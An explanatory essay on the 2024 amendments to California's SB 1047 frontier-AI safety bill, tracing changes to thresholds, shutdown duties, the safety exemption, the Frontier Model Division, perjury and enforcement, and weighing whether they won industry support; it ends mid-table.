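# The 2024 amendments to California's SB 1047 and whether concessions to industry won support

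## The bill, the parties and what counts as winning support

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Lawmakers amended it ten times, both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Several amendments addressed objections from the technology industry. The largest changes came in August, when Wiener dropped a proposed state agency, a perjury clause and most penalties for violations that had harmed no one. Whether such concessions won support depends partly on what counts as support, because an organization or a politician can become more favorable to a bill in several ways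 without endorsing it.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further, would have produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify.

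The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included losses on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

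The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report any safety incident to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

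The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and began the planning process for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

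### Sponsors, supporters and opponents

In California the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside organization that proposes or promotes it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. KQED described the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organized a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. Economic Security California Action works on economic inequality and corporate power. It complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and it praised a clause that would have made cloud companies and developers publish uniform prices. The final text has no such clause, so at least one sponsor lost something it had argued for.

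The earliest list of positions is in the analysis for the hearing of April 2, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It has 41 supporters, counting the sponsors. Most were AI safety organizations, small technology firms and investors, though an ironworkers' council was there too. The nine opponents were all associations:

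- the California Chamber of Commerce
- the California Manufacturers and Technology Association
- the Civil Justice Association of California, which seeks limits on lawsuits
- TechNet
- the Chamber of Progress
- the Computer and Communications Industry Association
- the Software and Information Industry Association
- the Association of National Advertisers
- the Insights Association, which represents market researchers

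A coalition of these associations argued that federal agencies were already developing standards for large models and that a separate state law would cause confusion. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that the bill regulated models built on existing ones less strictly than new ones, and said this would entrench the largest companies. Wiener answered that the bill's duties applied to only a handful of developers and that most startups would have no new obligations.

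By June, committee staff had listed 19 outright opponents. Some, such as associations of fuel retailers and land title companies, had no obvious connection with training AI models. The companies that did train them were missing from both lists, but The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google had each sent lawmakers lengthy letters. The official lists alone therefore leave out the firms with the most at stake.

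### The ten amended versions

The dates below come from the legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* gives the same dates for the five Assembly versions. The suspense file is the list of costly bills that an appropriations committee holds until it decides which may proceed.

| Version (2024) | Origin of the changes | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
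| March 20 | Author's amendments, Senate Judiciary Committee | Committee approved the bill with further changes, April 2 |
| April 8 | Senate Judiciary Committee | Bill went to Senate Governmental Organization Committee |
| April 16 | Author's amendments, Senate Governmental Organization Committee | Committee approved the bill, April 23 |
| April 30 | Author's amendments, Senate Appropriations Committee | Suspense file, May 6; committee approved the bill with changes, May 16 |
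| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | Senate passed the bill, May 21 |
| June 5 | Author's amendments, Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | Committee approved the bill with changes, June 18 |
| June 20 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill with changes, July 2 |
| July 3 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Suspense file, August 7; Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with changes, August 15 |
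| August 19 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Bill went to the Assembly floor |
| August 22 | Assembly floor | Assembly passed the bill, August 28; Senate accepted the Assembly's changes, August 29 |

The middle column records procedure, not who asked for each change, since a bill's author often negotiates the wording of committee amendments in advance. Not every amendment was a concession. In June, for example, the Assembly privacy committee made an optional scheme for outside audits mandatory. Anyone who commented between August 15 and August 19 was responding to changes that had not yet appeared in an official version of the bill.

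### How organizations register a position

An organization registers its position on a bill by sending a letter through the Legislature's online portal or directly to a committee. Staff then list the organization in the analysis they write for members before the hearing. The hearing adds little information about positions. When the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved SB 1047 on July 2, its chair allowed each side two main witnesses with about two minutes to speak, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Everyone else gave a name, an organization and a position. The letters are public records, but the Legislature did not post them online. CalMatters (2026) reported that two Assembly members had introduced bills to change this. Unless an organization published its own letter, outsiders mostly see the lists of names in the analyses and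 the passages that staff chose to quote.

The June analysis of SB 1047 grouped organizations' positions under four headings. "Support" means that an organization wants the bill to pass as written. "Support if amended", the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, means that an organization is sympathetic to the bill but attaches a condition to its support. "Oppose unless amended", the position of California Life Sciences and BSA, a software trade association, means that particular changes could end an organization's opposition. "Oppose" includes no such condition, although the organization's letter may list demands. An organization that withdraws its opposition without endorsing the bill is neutral.

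Committees record these positions differently. The Senate Human Services Committee notes only clear support for, or opposition to, the current version of a bill. The California Senate's *Letter Policy*, which sets out another committee's rules, counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition and rejects "support if amended" letters. Neither committee heard SB 1047, but the Senate Judiciary analysis in April had two headings, support and opposition, while the Assembly's in June had four. A group could therefore appear to soften its position between April and June only because the second committee used more exact labels.

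Old positions also tend to persist because, under the California Senate's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters*, staff assume that a position is unchanged until the organization sends a new letter. The passage from the Chamber of Progress in the June analysis of SB 1047 is identical to the one in the April analysis, although five new versions of the bill had appeared in between. Perhaps none of them affected the group's objection, or perhaps the group didn't revise its letter.

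A supporter can also drop off the list without changing position, because a letter sent to one committee may not reach the next. Five of the April supporters, including the Future of Life Institute and the AI company Imbue, were missing from the June list, but that alone is poor evidence that they had turned against the bill.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Welcome to Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* gives the current deadline for letters as noon one week before a hearing. If the same rule held in 2024, letters for the June 18 hearing were due on June 11. Their writers could respond to the June 5 version of the bill, but could hardly respond to the amendments that the committee proposed in the same analysis that listed their names. The Senate Appropriations Committee does not list positions in its analyses, which leaves a gap in the record for the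 spring.

### Five things a concession might win

The most a concession could win is an endorsement, shown by a letter of support or an equally plain public statement from an organization that had previously opposed the bill or set conditions. Praise for the amendments does not count as an endorsement, since a critic can welcome a change and still want the bill to fail.

Neutrality helps a bill's author less than support does, but it is often the realistic aim because it ends a lobby's opposition. The shift is easy to see when it happens. In the same summer, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1864, a bill on pesticide use near schools. CalChamber (2024) told its members that it had removed its opposition after amendments of June 26 narrowed the bill, and it changed its listed position to neutral. A similar notice for SB 1047 would be strong evidence that concessions had worked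 on the business lobby.

Milder opposition is much harder to measure. An organization might move from "oppose" to "oppose unless amended", drop an objection from its letters, or lobby less. The Chamber's coalition is a borderline case. In the June analysis, it granted that recent amendments "take important steps in responding to the open-source community", meaning developers who release their models for others to download and modify. But it repeated that the bill made the AI business too risky in California, and it stayed on the list of opponents. One conciliatory sentence in a letter opposing the bill should count for very little unless the organization also asks for less in later letters.

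Legislators' votes should be considered separately, because an amendment can reassure a lawmaker without changing any trade association's position. A bill needs a majority of all the members of each house, present or not, so a member who abstains hurts it nearly as much as one who votes no. The Senate offers the best comparison because it voted on the bill in May and again in late August, with five amended versions in between. The Assembly held only one floor vote, so a member's support there would count as won by the amendments if the member cited them to explain a yes vote, or opposed an earlier version in committee and supported the last one on the floor.

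Governor Newsom's signature was the support that decided whether the bill became law, and his veto shows that the concessions did not win it. They might still have brought him closer to signing. One could judge this by comparing his stated reasons for the veto with the parts of the bill that the amendments had changed, and by looking at what he was willing to sign afterward.

### Why timing does not settle cause

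Dates can mislead, because an organization that changes its position a week after an amendment may be responding to the amendment, but also to its members, the press or the growing likelihood that the bill will pass. For example, the state council of the Service Employees International Union appears as a supporter on the June list but was not on the April list. Five amended versions of the bill came between the two, yet a union had no obvious reason to be won over by changes that the Chamber described as a response to open-source developers.

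Unchanged opposition is just as ambiguous. Suppose a company objects to a new agency and to liability for harm, and either would be enough to make it oppose a bill. If the bill's author removes the agency, the company will still oppose the bill, just as it would if it had never cared about the agency. But the concession has removed one of its two objections, and a later bill without the liability might win its neutrality. Opposition might also have grown if the author had conceded nothing, with more groups joining and more money behind them, and an unchanged number of opponents cannot rule that out.

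Opponents also have a reason to withhold approval while a bill can still change, because they can offer to drop their opposition in return for amendments. This reason weakened after the last amendments on August 22 and disappeared once both houses had passed the bill, because the governor could sign or veto it but not rewrite it. Letters sent to Newsom in September are therefore a somewhat better guide to what an organization thought of the final text than letters written in June.

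The most useful evidence is a written condition set before the bill is amended. If an organization names the changes it wants, the bill's author makes some of them, and the organization cites them in explaining its new position, the case that they caused the shift is fairly strong, as it was with the Chamber and AB 1864. Comparing organizations that got what they asked for with those that did not can also help, although the author may have chosen to satisfy those who were already close to agreement.

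## Changes made between March and July 2024

Eight versions of SB 1047 appeared between March 20 and July 3. Wiener narrowed the bill for critics who feared it would burden small companies and open-source developers, while committees and supporters won new duties and stricter oversight, sometimes in the same set of amendments. One of the largest changes, in June, removed an exemption for models that a developer could show to be safe. The industry had attacked the exemption, but removing it gave developers more to do.

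### The safety determination in the March version

The early bill treated covered models differently according to whether the developer could rule out danger. The danger in question was a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable a critical harm that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had such a capability or came close to one. It had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model, such as someone removing its safeguards. The bill as introduced in February and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 20 version show how the process worked:

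1. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make the determination. It had to take account of guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and from the proposed Frontier Model Division, as well as industry practice. It could also rely on a comparison. The determination was open to any model that would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than a model that already had a positive determination.
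2. If the answer was yes, the developer certified its reasons to the division under penalty of perjury. It could then train and release the model without the bill's main safety duties.
3. If the answer was no, the developer could still train the model. First it had to meet the duties on security, shutdown and a written protocol that survived into the final bill, and also follow all the relevant guidance. It could not start while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
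4. After training, the developer tested the model and tried again. A positive determination at this stage ended the extra duties, and the developer had to send the division its test results.
5. If the answer was still no, the developer could release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. It then had to certify its compliance every year.

Unlike the February version, the March version also protected developers that made honest mistakes. A developer that reported a good-faith error within 30 days of finishing training, and stopped operating the model until it complied, would not be in violation. Another clause, which was hard to reconcile with this one, denied the protection to any developer that had overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks. A sentence added by April 16 resolved the conflict in developers' favor by providing that an error reported in good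 faith no longer counted as unreasonable.

### April: an optional exemption and a wider perjury clause

On April 16 Wiener renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall determine" to "may determine". A developer that accepted the full duties could now begin training without considering whether its model qualified. The new name was also more accurate, since the clause had always been an exemption from the duties, not a license to train.

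The April 16 text also softened enforcement. Earlier wording said the Attorney General "shall" sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law, and the new wording said "may".

Other changes that spring made the bill tougher. In February the threat of perjury applied only to the certificate that a developer filed before training. By April 16 it also applied to the certificate filed after testing and to the annual certificate of compliance, as the Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested. The perjury clause that Wiener gave up in August was therefore broader than the one he had first proposed. The April text also allowed punitive damages, which the February text did not mention, and required developers to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

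### June: cost, fine-tuning and shutdown

Wiener responded to critics most directly in his amendments of June 5, two weeks after the Senate passed the bill. The amendments changed which models the bill covered, who was responsible for a model after someone else had trained it further, and what a developer had to be able to switch off. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then revised all three provisions, and its changes appeared in the June 20 version.

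| Provision | April 16 | June 5 | June 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or performance likely to match such a model | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | The same until 2027, when the division could change the number of operations |
| Point at which a fine-tuned model became a separate model | None | More than 25 percent of the computation used to train the original | 3 × 10^25 operations |
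| What the shutdown duty reached | The model, all copies and all derivatives in the custody of "a person" | Copies and derivatives held by the original developer or a computing cluster's operator, with an exception for some licenses | Training, the model itself and any derivatives that the developer controlled |

The June 5 text deleted a performance test that hardly anyone had defended and added a minimum training cost. Under the April wording, the bill could still cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if it was likely to perform as well as a larger one on common benchmarks. The Senate Judiciary Committee had complained that the definition was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Under the June text, a model had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the developer would estimate that cost from average market prices for cloud computing.

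The change reassured small companies, but it also meant the bill would likely cover less over time. As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models for less money, and the deleted test would have covered those models. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that supporters of regulation thought the new limit weakened the bill and would shorten its useful life. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the Legislature might have to lower the $100 million floor if 10^26 operations came to cost less than that and models of that size proved dangerous.

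In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought the $100 million floor would make little practical difference. He expected the largest models soon to cost far more than that, so a developer spending less would be building something weaker than an existing model and could claim the limited duty exemption anyway. He thought the floor mostly saved such developers some paperwork and made it harder to misrepresent the bill as a threat to them. His argument was reasonable while the exemption existed, but the Assembly committee abolished it two weeks later. The floor mattered more after that, because a developer above it had no exemption left to claim.

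The fine-tuning threshold addressed a different complaint. Under the April text, a model remained a "derivative" of the original however much further training it received, and the original developer had to take steps against its misuse. The June 5 amendments treated a model as new if its further training used more than 25 percent of the original computation. On June 20, the Assembly committee replaced this share with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which helped the developers of the very largest models. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the threshold fell from 2.5 × 10^26 operations to about an eighth of that. For a model barely over the 10^26 line, the change was slightly worse for the original developer, because the threshold rose from 25 to 30 percent of the original computation.

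The Assembly committee recognized that neither rule gave original developers much protection against tampering. Citing OpenAI, it estimated that a model's behavior began to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Leaked figures, which the committee treated with caution, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. A user could therefore make a model dangerous long before becoming legally responsible for it. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes.

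The shutdown requirement had alarmed open-source developers most. The early text covered copies on machines in the custody of "a person", without saying which person. Critics took this to mean that a company would have to be able to shut down copies that strangers had downloaded, which would make open release nearly impossible. The June 5 version named the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. It also excluded models obtained under a license that the licensor did not grant at its discretion or negotiate separately. This seems to describe a standard open-source license, but the California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and inadequate.

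The much simpler June 20 wording counted an unmodified copy as a derivative and limited the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, so a developer no longer had to be able to shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. The committee added that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its hardware rather than the model. Critics got what they had asked for on shutdown. However, the Chamber had also objected to liability for what other people did with a model, and the June text still required reasonable safeguards against critical harm from all derivatives, including those outside the developer's control.

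Several smaller changes in the June 5 text also favored developers. The test for the exemption changed from "reasonably exclude the possibility" to "reasonable assurance," with a new definition under which reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Penalties became a percentage of the cost of computing power alone, rather than of all development costs except labor. The text also ruled out civil penalties for violations before 2026.

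### What the Assembly committee strengthened

The committee described its June amendments as clarifying and strengthening the bill, and most of them did add to developers' duties or the state's powers. The bill had previously required developers to audit their own compliance and use outside auditors only "as appropriate". In April the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, had argued that large companies should not audit themselves. It asked for audits by the Frontier Model Division or by independent auditors that the division had certified. The committee adopted the second option. From January 1, 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The annual audits in the final bill were to start two years earlier.

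The committee also rewrote the rule against releasing dangerous models. Under earlier versions, developers were to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The committee found in a dictionary that "refrain" can mean resisting a passing impulse, and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to do their best. It changed the wording to "shall not" release. This probably changed less than the committee suggested, since the Senate Judiciary Committee had already read the old wording as a prohibition in April. Still, it removed an argument a company might have tried in court.

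A more substantial addition let the division change the computing thresholds by regulation from 2027. The committee saw reasons to move them in either direction. Models trained with 10^25 operations, the level of a comparable European Union threshold, might one day prove dangerous, while models at 10^26 might come to look harmless beside much larger ones. But the division could not change the $100 million minimum cost, so it had little room to bring in smaller models. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, a model trained with a tenth as many would cost about $10 million and stay outside the bill whatever threshold the division chose. The division had more freedom over fine-tuning, for which the June text set no minimum cost.

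The committee created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise these powers. The governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and legislative leaders would choose the other two. Developers thus gained representation in a division that now had more power over them, but Wiener removed the division from the bill two months later.

Some of the committee's other edits eased developers' duties:

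- It deleted the rule against starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained, and kept only the ban on using or releasing one.
- Developers now had to "consider" official guidance, where earlier versions had told them to implement all of it. The Chamber's coalition had called the original requirement unworkable.
- For harm caused by a model acting on its own, the conduct now had to amount to a serious or violent felony if a person had done it.

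However, the committee expanded the definition of critical harm to include mass casualties from cyberattacks or autonomous conduct, even if the damage was less than $500 million. It also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto other machines and claim that the copy was a derivative, exempt from most of the bill.

Wiener agreed to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee on enforcement and stronger whistleblower protection, and the committee approved the bill with further changes on July 2. These changes kept the definition of a new covered model, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) gave the same thresholds in its summary of the July 3 version.

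### The "catch-22" objection

The dispute over the safety determination shows why it can be hard to say whether a change was a concession. In the April analysis, the Chamber's coalition argued that the bill made it impossible to train advanced models. The coalition wrote that developers had to make a positive safety determination before training a model, but could not know whether the model was safe until they had trained and tested it. It said this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22".

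The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. The text required a developer to decide whether it could make a positive determination, and a developer that answered no could still train the model once it had put the safeguards in place. The committee expected most developers to answer no, because no one could know much about such powerful models in advance.

The committee read the text correctly, and two weeks later the change from "shall" to "may" made its reading harder to dispute. Yet the Chamber made almost the same argument in June, replacing the old term with "limited duty exemption". It still wrote that the bill "requires developers to make the determination before they initiate training", which had not been true since April 16.

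The objection was partly reasonable. If most developers could not qualify for the exemption before training, their first chance to claim it was of little use, and they would have to prepare for the full duties. A developer might still qualify by comparing its planned model with an existing one, and testing after training gave it a second chance. The objection is a reason to think that the exemption was narrow, but it does not show that the bill prevented anyone from training a model.

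The Assembly committee was more sympathetic to developers than the Senate's had been. It found the requirement to assess a model "before it exists" confusing, and quoted the Chamber's letter to explain why developers were in an impossible position. It also had its own reason for abolishing the exemption. The bill assumed that models above a certain size were inherently risky, so the committee saw little sense in fully exempting some of them. From June 20, the bill required every developer of a covered model to adopt a protocol and assess the risks.

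The Chamber had complained that developers could not use the exemption, and the committee responded by removing it. This resolved the catch-22 but raised costs for any developer that could have shown its model to be harmless. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argued that the change made compliance more expensive without improving safety. That seems right for a model clearly weaker than others already in use, but less so for one whose developer might have been too confident in certifying it.

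## August 2024: the agency, the perjury clause and enforcement before harm

On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 with amendments that removed the Frontier Model Division, the threat of prosecution for perjury and most fines for violations that had harmed no one. Wiener said the changes addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" but did not meet every request, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Each removal was partial. For example, the division's main powers went to the agency that would have housed it, and the Attorney General could still sue a developer before any harm occurred.

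### What the August 22 amendments added

The August 19 version already contained all three removals, three days before the final floor amendments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* quoted that version at length, and his quotations include a few words from the July 3 text that lawmakers had since struck out, such as a deadline for sending documents to the Frontier Model Division. He was therefore copying from a version marked to show changes since July, which fits August 19 and not August 22. The penalties, damages and injunctions he quoted match the final text. He also described the division and the perjury clause as gone and the board as having nine members.

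In the passages Mowshowitz quoted, the floor amendments made only one change of meaning, which corrected a mistake. The August 19 wording required a developer's tests to evaluate whether the covered model posed an unreasonable risk while its derivatives did not. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the last version requires the tests to evaluate whether each of them poses such a risk. Anyone who changed position between August 19 and the final votes was therefore not responding to a further cut in the penalties.

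### The Frontier Model Division

The July 3 text placed the division inside the existing Government Operations Agency, which also contains the Department of Technology. The objection to the division was mainly about bureaucracy. Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that some stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He said the amendments kept the division's three most important responsibilities: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and setting rules for auditors.

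The July 3 text gave the division twelve tasks in all, and most of them ended in August.

| Division's task on July 3 | Final text |
|---|---|
| Review developers' annual certificates and publish a summary of findings | Ended; developers send statements to the Attorney General |
| Advise the Attorney General on possible violations | Ended |
| Issue safety standards and guidance, including guidance on audits | Government Operations Agency, with binding rules for audits |
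| Publish anonymized reports of safety incidents | Ended; developers report incidents to the Attorney General |
| Describe AI events that would probably amount to a state of emergency | Ended |
| Appoint a committee to advise the governor on AI emergencies | Ended |
| Appoint an advisory committee on open-source AI | Ended |
| Charge fees to cover its costs | Ended |
| Draft model jury instructions | Ended; the bill itself lists factors for courts to consider |
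| Update the computing thresholds by 2027 and every year after | Government Operations Agency |
| Review its guidance every two years | Government Operations Agency, which must issue guidance every year |
| Publish dollar thresholds adjusted for inflation | Ended, though the adjustments continue |

Under the amended bill, the Attorney General would receive the documents once meant for the division but take on little of its other work. Developers would send their protocols, statements of compliance and incident reports to the Attorney General's office, and computing-cluster operators would show it their customer records on request. The bill no longer provided a specialist body to read these documents and flag possible violations, so the Attorney General's lawyers would have had to judge a developer's testing methods themselves or find experts who could.

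The final text, however, would have given the public more information. Under the July 3 text, developers would have sent complete protocols and audit reports to the division, and the public would have received only the division's summary. The final text required developers to publish both documents, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information. The Attorney General could request the unredacted copies, which the bill exempted from public records requests. Calvin presented the publication requirement as a consequence of removing the division. A company that disliked the new agency might not have preferred a requirement to publish.

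The final text kept the Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine. The seats for the open-source community and the AI industry remained, and the governor would fill three new ones with experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would choose two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose the other two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. This seems to rule out employees and shareholders of the companies that trained covered models, so the industry's representative would have had to come from elsewhere.

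The board now had to approve every regulation and piece of guidance from the Government Operations Agency before it took effect, rather than supervise a division. The agency's audit rules and safety guidance also had to be consistent with guidance from two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. This partly addressed the complaint that California's standards would conflict with federal ones.

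Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still opposed the bill. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. He was partly right about the agency. It would still have had the power to change the computing thresholds, under a different name, so the amendments would not have satisfied a company that objected to state officials having that power. The rules for auditors became stricter, since the division could only have issued guidance on audits. Open-source developers lost an advisory committee that would have written testing guidelines for harmless open models and advised the Legislature on tax credits for their makers. They kept one seat on the board, now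 one of nine.

Still, the change mattered to anyone worried that the division might become a permanent AI regulator. A body with its own staff, its own fee income and duties ranging from jury instructions to states of emergency could easily have grown into one. That was less likely to happen with a few tasks assigned to an agency that had many other responsibilities.

### The perjury clause

The July 3 text required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with the bill's safety duties. They had to do so within 30 days of first releasing a covered model and again every year while the model remained in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate. It had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, assess the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them, and explain how the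 officer had verified compliance.

Critics said that developers could go to jail for getting such judgments wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) collected several versions of the claim. The startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could be jailed "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In a more extreme version, the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to imprison people for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research. That had no basis in the bill, because the division could only advise the Attorney General and could not prosecute anyone.

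Perjury is a felony in California, with a sentence of two to four years. As Brookings explained, prosecutors must show that the defendant willfully stated that information was true while knowing it was false. An officer who honestly but wrongly judged a model to be safe would not have committed perjury. Wiener made the same point in his reply to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." He added that neither a wrong prediction about a model's performance nor harm from the model would amount to perjury.

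The usual claim was therefore a misreading, but a more modest worry is easier to defend. California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer who swore that the company had complied, without seriously trying to check, would have taken a real legal risk. The certificate also covered duties that depended on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", on which an officer and a prosecutor might disagree. Honest belief would have been a defense, but a company might have preferred not to rely on it. Brookings noted a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause as a weapon.

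Such a case was unlikely. Brookings observed that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove. The threat of prosecution mostly reminds people to be truthful. Brookings thought criminal liability might be appropriate for someone who deliberately lied about precautions against a catastrophe, but doubted that removing the clause would make much difference. The clause had probably become more useful to the bill's opponents than to its supporters, since repeating that "developers could go to jail" is easier than explaining the definition of willfulness.

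The final text replaced the sworn certificates with "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the Attorney General. The same senior officer had to sign them, and the contents were nearly the same. Brookings and Campus Technology both described the replacement as civil liability for false statements, but the final text sets no separate fine for them. Calvin wrote, more precisely, that the statements would come under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency, and that the bill created no new criminal liability. Any existing criminal law that covered such a lie would have stayed in force.

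Together with the change in fines, this concession weakened the penalties for false statements that led to no harm. Suppose an officer falsely told the state that the company had run a set of dangerous-capability tests, and nothing bad happened. Under the July 3 text, the officer risked prosecution for perjury and the company risked a fine of millions of dollars. Under the final text, the Attorney General could do little under the bill itself except ask for a court order, but could still use whatever remedies other state laws provided.

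### Penalties, injunctions and damages

Calvin said the change to enforcement answered concerns about "premature enforcement". In July, the AI company Anthropic had asked for the bill to focus on companies that caused catastrophes instead of on pre-harm enforcement, which is legal action by the state before any harm occurs. The change differed by remedy. A civil penalty is a fine, damages compensate for a loss, and an injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something.

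Civil penalties changed the most. Under the July 3 text, the state could seek one for any violation from 2026 onward, even if it caused no harm. The final text kept the maximums of 10 and 30 percent of the model's computing cost but allowed penalties only for violations that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

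This condition was far easier to meet than the bill's definition of critical harm. One injury would have been enough, and the final text set no minimum for property damage. If a developer's weak security let someone steal a trained model, the theft might have qualified even if the thief never used the model. Mowshowitz's summary that the bill allowed fines only for violations that led to critical harm was therefore too narrow.

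By contrast, the amendments loosened the limits on injunctions. The July 3 text allowed courts to order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused one of the same kinds of harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text dropped that condition and replaced the list of orders with "injunctive or declaratory relief". Declaratory relief is a ruling on whether the developer has broken the law.

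Calvin called this a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. That test is hard to meet, so a judge might well have refused to halt a model over a flaw in its paperwork. But the Attorney General could have asked for an order to fix a dangerously weak protocol before the danger became imminent. The July 3 text seemed to forbid such an order. On this point, the August amendments arguably gave the state more power to act early.

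The final text let the Attorney General sue over any violation, but allowed the largest fines only when critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings described the change too broadly, writing that the Attorney General could now sue only in those circumstances, and called it the most significant amendment to the bill. Mowshowitz described this part correctly. He thought a court could still order a developer to fix a violation or stop, but considered that a high bar and called the loss of earlier fines "a huge change".

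Limits on enforcement before harm also predated the August amendments. The June 20 text already required harm or imminent risk for injunctions and for orders to delete a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the same limit as applying to damages and shutdown orders, although the text put those in a separate paragraph without the condition. The July 3 text explicitly applied the limit to shutdown orders. By August, fines were therefore the state's main means of enforcement against a developer whose model had not yet hurt anyone, and Wiener agreed to give them up in such cases.

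The damages provisions changed least. Both the July 3 text and the final text allowed the Attorney General to recover monetary damages and, under the state's general rules, punitive damages. Neither text separately required harm, but this made little difference because there is nothing to compensate when a violation causes no loss.

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. The maximum penalty would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. In 2027, the Attorney General finds that the company's safety and security protocol lacks the explanation the bill requires of when the company would shut the model down.

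| Situation | Maximum penalty, July 3 | Maximum penalty, final text | Injunction, July 3 | Injunction, final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
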